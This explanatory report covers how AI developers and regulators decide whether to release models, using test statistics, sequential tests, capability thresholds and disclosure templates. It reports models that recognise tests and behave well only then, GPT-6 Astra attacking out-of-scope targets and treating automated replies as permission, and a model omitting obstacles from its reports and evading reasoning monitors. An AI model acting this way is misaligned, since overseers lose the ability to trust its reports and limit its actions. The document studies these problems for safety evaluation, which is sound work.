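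The developer now considers a test of fixed size, and will deploy if Λ is at most 0.04.

| Tests | Failures allowed | Acceptable model released | Unsafe model released | Expected cost of decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0% | 0% | $8.0 million |
| 20,000 | 9 | 46% | 0.50% | $5.3 million |
| 40,000 | 24 | 84% | 0.45% | $2.2 million |
| 80,000 | 53 | 98% | 0.09% | $0.3 million |

Going from 40,000 to 80,000 tests saves another $1.8 million, so it is worth doing if each extra test costs less than about $45, including judging and any delay.

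By contrast, a test of 6,433 prompts, the minimum in the earlier table, has almost no value. A clean result would bring the odds to exactly 1/L, where deploying is no better than holding back, and after any other result the developer would still hold back. A minimum sample size is therefore a poor guide to how large a test to run, although it shows what a clean result would justify.

The same reasoning applies to the model that recognises tests with probability 0.3. At τ = 0.01, more tests of that kind have no value because every result leads to holding back.

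### Stopping a test early

The table assumes that the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who instead keeps testing until a clean run appears, and reports only that run, can make an unsafe model pass. After 299 clean tests, the usual 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 1%. But a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% will eventually produce 299 harmless answers in a row, after 1,919 tests on average.

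Reporting all the tests doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer checks an ordinary significance test after every answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that continuous checking is guaranteed to give a "significant" result eventually, even when there is nothing to find.

The decision rule is less affected by when testing stops, provided that Λ counts every trial. The reason for stopping makes no difference to updated beliefs, which depend only on the prior and the probability of the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls this the stopping rule principle. The paper adds that the test items must be in random order, and that choosing items adaptively or changing the model during the test can invalidate the result. However, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that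 Bayesian measures of evidence are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and hypotheses.

Sequential tests provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model is acceptable. With an unsafe rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005, each harmless answer multiplies the stake by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each harmful answer halves it. If the model is unsafe, the average multiplier is

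0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1,

so the gambler can't expect to gain. At higher harm rates the average is below 1. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, whenever the gambler chooses to stop. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process.

The stake is 1/Λ, so a developer who deploys as soon as Λ reaches 0.01 satisfies the decision rule for even prior odds and L = 100, and also releases an unsafe model at most 1% of the time. An acceptable model takes about 30,000 tests on average to reach this threshold, and a few failures along the way only delay deployment. Abraham Wald's likelihood-ratio test, published in 1945, also has a lower limit on the stake, at which the tester gives up.

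Results from successive stages can be multiplied in the same way. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that this is safe for e-values, the numbers an e-process produces, but ordinary p-values lose their validity if the decision to stop depends on the data. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to estimate a language model's average risk. It chooses informative samples to label and can stop at any round once its interval for that risk is narrow enough.

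Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to auditors who choose each new case based on the last. They test two claims at once: that the model performs well enough on every group of inputs above a certain size, and that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which it doesn't. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Rejecting the first claim shows that the model has a fault, but rejecting the second shows only that it passed this auditor's audit. To conclude that the model has no such fault, the developer also needs to know that the auditor would eventually have found any that existed.

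### The running case

The developer with a billion expected requests can now make its decision. The figures are illustrative, and the decision depends on all of these assumptions:

1. The model is either unsafe, with a harm rate of one in a million in deployment, or acceptable, with a rate of one in 100 million. That means about 1,000 harmful answers or about ten.
2. Each harmful answer costs $1 million, and the release is worth $20 million before those costs. Deploying an unsafe model then loses $980 million and holding back an acceptable one loses $10 million, so L is 98, or roughly 100.
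3. Two of the developer's ten earlier models of this kind turned out to be unsafe, so the prior chance is 20% and τ is 0.04.
4. The test prompts are independent draws from the requests the model will receive, and the judge makes no mistakes.
5. If the model is unsafe, there is a 10% chance that it recognises the test and passes every trial.
6. A probe flags 80% of unsafe positive controls, including those that recognise tests, and 5% of acceptable models. The new model resembles the controls, and the probe's errors are unrelated to the test results.

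If the model couldn't recognise tests, the developer would need about 3.3 million prompts with no harmful answer. The developer runs five million and sees no harmful answer. The probability of this result is 95% for an acceptable model and 10.6% for an unsafe one, almost always because the unsafe model recognises the test. Λ is therefore 0.11, which is too high, and more prompts can't bring it below 0.1. If the probe then also finds nothing, its ratio of 0.20/0.95 lowers Λ to 0.023. The chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.6%, and the developer should release the model.

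That conclusion would hold for anyone whose prior chance is below about 30%. It is more sensitive to assumption 5 than to the prior. If the chance of recognising the test were 20% instead of 10%, Λ would be 0.045 and the developer should hold the model back. Another five million clean prompts would lower Λ only from 0.0235 to 0.0233, so better estimates of test recognition would help more. Assumption 4 matters just as much. If both kinds of model fail 20 times less often on the test prompts than on real requests, Λ is about 0.17, and the developer needs 100 million prompts to bring it back to 0.023.

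Without the probe, the developer could still release the model in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a new type will be safe for its whole lifetime, but they may support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. The record from those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet. According to the 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad, later work combines such staged releases with conservative Bayesian bounds.

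Suppose the developer first lets the model answer ten million requests, 1% of the total, and checks every answer. Given the clean prompts alone, the chance that the model is unsafe is 2.7%. An unsafe model would give about ten harmful answers in this stage on average, and has about a one-in-20,000 chance of giving none. An acceptable model has a 90% chance of giving none. The stage has an expected net loss of about $170,000. If the developer releases the model fully only after a clean first stage, the expected gain from the full release is about $8.7 million, so the first stage is well worth its cost.

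Because the first stage is real use, this calculation no longer depends on the model mistaking a test for real use. It still assumes that monitoring catches every harmful answer and that early users resemble later ones. The plan would fail if the model behaved well only until the full release, or if attackers arrived only then.

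## Thresholds that developers and governments use

In the release decisions they explained in 2026, developers mostly compared test results and expert opinions with thresholds written in words, and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed them. They did not use a formula based on costs and prior odds. The table lists the main cases, along with two tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes findings but does not license models.

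| Model | Measure | Threshold | Who judged | Number published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of Anthropic's research due to AI | A sustained doubling | Anthropic | The threshold |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Risk from misalignment | A verbal rating, "low" | Anthropic | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ability to carry out cyber attacks | Two verbal conditions | OpenAI | Test scores, but no cut-off |
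| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within its authorised scope | None reported | OpenAI | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Out-of-scope attacks in a simulation | None | AISI | 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Taking over a simulated company network | None | AISI | 12 of 12 runs |

### Anthropic's ratings

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic considered whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Checking this threshold requires a guess about how fast the research would have gone without AI. Suppose a team finishes 30 projects in a quarter. If it would have finished 20 without AI, the speed-up is 1.5 and the model is below the threshold. If it would have finished 14, the speed-up is 2.1 and the model is above it.

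Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 5 relies on comparison instead. It describes the model as similar to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability and not close to replacing the company's own scientists and engineers.

Anthropic rates misalignment risk entirely in words. Its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated alignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The risk was also rated "very low" for Opus 5, but "low" for Opus 5.5. Readers can see that the rating got worse between those two models, but they can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or which rating would have prevented a release.

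This reliance on judgement is partly deliberate. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations, says that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, gives less weight to binary thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk. Judgement also matters more because the strongest models now score near the maximum on many of the concrete tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

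### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions for a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it meets either one:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them;
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

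OpenAI did not put a number on "many" or define how well protected a target must be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. These expert tests are the most relevant evidence for the first condition,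 which concerns unknown flaws, because a benchmark of known flaws can't show that a model meets it.

Reaching the Critical level meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards for Astra, but it did not block the model's release. The company judged the safeguards sufficient. In its tests of attempts to get around restrictions on cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra, though OpenAI has further protections, such as classifiers and account monitoring. The company did not state what refusal rate would have been too low.

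In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never tried to break in. OpenAI's post does not give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate.

According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and planned to limit the system's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first.

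### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. Without a published score or pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether its successor had to meet the same standard.

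That successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. It is also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, which InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes as the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes safety findings from the GPT-6.2 system card. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that because test scores become more misleading as models improve, a similar score means that safety is getting worse.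 The monitoring result is the most worrying for the release decision, since OpenAI cited this kind of monitoring as a safeguard when it released GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests by a government institute

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested the model with the classifiers that block cyber attacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on.

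Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked others. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation.

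The percentages are hard to interpret without the number of runs. They could come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, which would give Astra a 95% interval of about 17% to 44%. They could also come from 140 and 30 attacks in 480 runs each, which would narrow that interval to about 25% to 33%. The finding is a warning that Astra does this more often than earlier models, but AISI set no rate above which a model should not be released.

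AISI's newest result, from December 2026, bears directly on OpenAI's second condition for Critical. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The models received only the goal of taking control of the research section's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. From these counts, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

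The result supports OpenAI's designation, but it doesn't show how the models would do against a typical company. A configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, one important Windows defence was off, and no security team was there to respond. On the other hand, AISI thinks that a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

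Aviation regulators set limits in numbers. In Europe and the United States, a failure that would destroy a large aircraft must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Regulators' guidance derives this limit in three steps:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and new designs should do no worse.
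3. If an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, each may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The 100 is an assumption, but the first two figures come from accident records. Regulators do not apply the limit to software errors, because nobody can reliably estimate their probability. Instead, they require more rigorous development and checking for software whose errors would have worse consequences.

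In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers can't measure such a small increase, so they use simpler targets, such as limiting serious damage to the reactor core to at most once in 10,000 years of operation. They estimate this frequency by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, many of which have long service records.

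### Whether AI should have similar limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold, like those used in aviation, limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, is an ability that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards.

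They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these address the harm society wants to avoid. A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the developer is accepting. Two companies could both call a capability "critical" while tolerating very different chances of disaster. A limit on risk would also make it possible to compare dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons.

The main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. Suppose a regulator allows a model to cause at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and the model answers a billion requests a year. If each request were equally risky, the limit would be a 10⁻¹³ chance of catastrophe per request. Confirming that the model meets this limit with ordinary tests would take about 30 trillion trials without a failure, or 30,000 years of the model's normal use.

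A developer could try to estimate the risk in parts, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose ten groups a year try to use the model for a catastrophic attack, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. To stay within the limit, the model's help may raise a group's chance of success by at most

10⁻⁴ / (10 × 0.05) = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.02 percentage points.

If there are 100 such groups instead of ten, the permitted increase falls to 0.002 points. Past failure rates are a poor guide for AI systems, unlike for pumps, because attackers look for weaknesses and share what they find. Models also change too quickly to build up a service record like that of an aircraft part.

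Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates improve, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to set them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. A developer starts with the level of risk it will tolerate. It then chooses measurable signs of danger, such as a benchmark score, and states how strong its safeguards must be once a model reaches that score.

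Aviation's treatment of software supports this compromise. Regulators set a numerical limit for an aircraft's other systems, but for software, whose failure rate nobody can estimate, they require evidence of how developers built and checked it. Nobody can estimate the failure rate of most of an AI model either, so copying the figure of 10⁻⁹ would set a precise limit that nobody could reliably check.

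### European and American rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also combines capabilities with risk. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, signatories must set out and justify their criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers may add risk estimates to these tiers. They must also leave a safety margin, and may release a model or continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm, so each developer proposes its own standard.

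California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an outside audit or set a threshold for auditors to apply. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's lawmakers have since amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely.

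Even a compulsory audit might have a narrow purpose. SB 1047 would have required developers to follow their own safety plans, and auditors would have checked whether developers complied with the law. An auditor could have confirmed that a developer followed its plan even if the plan was weak.

### What a developer should report

An auditor can check a safety claim only if the developer publishes enough detail. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. The review covered GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and 3, two early Gemini reports, and three Claude model cards. Kaur calls it preliminary, and it does not include the newer cards discussed here because its most recent disclosure dates from May 2025.

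Her remedy is a template of 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. The table shows the most important fields, completed for the earlier example of 520 prompts with no harmful answers. The assumed harm rates are 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the acceptable model, and the prompts are assumed to come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1.

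| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit and number of trials | 520 prompts |
| Harmful outputs | 0 |
| Answers generated per prompt | 1 |
| Effective sample size | about 274 |
| 95% upper bound, exact | 0.57% |
| 95% upper bound, adjusted for families | 0.82% |
| Evidence threshold τ | 0.04 (loss ratio 100, prior chance 20%) |
| Likelihood ratio, if prompts are independent | 0.77 |
| Claim the test supports | An upper bound on the harm rate |

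The template shows that the evidence from this test falls far short of the developer's own threshold of 0.04, although a press release could summarise the test as "no harmful outputs observed".

Other fields cover the test's success rate on a positive control, its false-alarm rate on acceptable models, and how closely the prompts match each kind of real use. The last field records whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to rule out. If so, Kaur recommends that the developer say so and name the other evidence it relies on, instead of building a larger benchmark.

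Most entries need only data a developer already has, but a few, such as the false-alarm rate, may need new experiments. A completed template also can't show that the developer chose the right categories of harm. Kaur wants independent evaluators to check both a test's results and whether its design can support the claim made for it.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Pre-registration means recording the rules of a test before seeing its results. Kaur recommends that developers record the categories of harm, the rates they want to detect, how they will choose prompts, and what results would justify deployment. Medical researchers also pre-register drug trials, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards.

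Suppose a developer plans to run 40,000 tests and release the model if it fails at most 22, as in an earlier example, but the model fails 25. Raising the limit by just three failures, to 25, increases the likelihood ratio from 0.0085 to 0.068. The evidence for release is eight times weaker and no longer meets the threshold of 0.01.

The record should also include the scoring rule, because METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

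Recording predictions also shows how well evaluators understand the models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in less than five and a half hours on its fastest run. A public record of such mistakes would help evaluators decide how much to trust their next forecast.

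### Safety margins

With a safety margin, a developer must act at a threshold set below the level it considers dangerous. The EU Code lists reasons for such a margin: a model may improve after its assessment, tests may not show its full ability, and safeguards may not work as expected. AISI has found that the measured capability of AI agents changes when they can use more computing power, so a model that stays below a threshold in a test with little computing power may cross it in a test with more.

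Past jumps in capability can help set the size of the margin. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on a set of long cyber attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer considers 50% dangerous, Sol is 23 points below the limit, but another 32-point jump would take the next model past it. To have safeguards ready in time, the developer would have to start work once a model scores 18%, which Sol had already exceeded.

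This works only if scores rise gradually. Sol failed every run of Zero Energy and the next model solved it every time, so the success rate gave no warning. A test that gives partial credit for each stage of an attack might have shown that Sol was getting close to solving it.

### When a model misses a threshold

The pre-registered plan should also state what happens if a model fails. The developer can hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or offer a limited version. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

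A developer can also fix the fault and test again. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to manipulate, then adjusted which risky requests the model would refuse. This partly solved the problem, according to thezvi. After such a fix, the developer should test on fresh prompts and report both the failed test and the new result.

Sometimes a threshold is wrong because, for example, the test might count harmless answers as failures. The developer can then correct the rule, but it should publish the reason and the result under the original rule, and have someone outside the project approve the change. Otherwise commercial pressure could determine which thresholds the developer considers mistaken.

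Competition can also weaken the commitment to act. *Semafor* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a policy, the same test result could lead to a pause one month and continued development the next, depending on how close a rival was. A rule that applied to every developer would remove this incentive to continue when a rival is close, but it would first need a threshold that they all accept and that an outsider can check.
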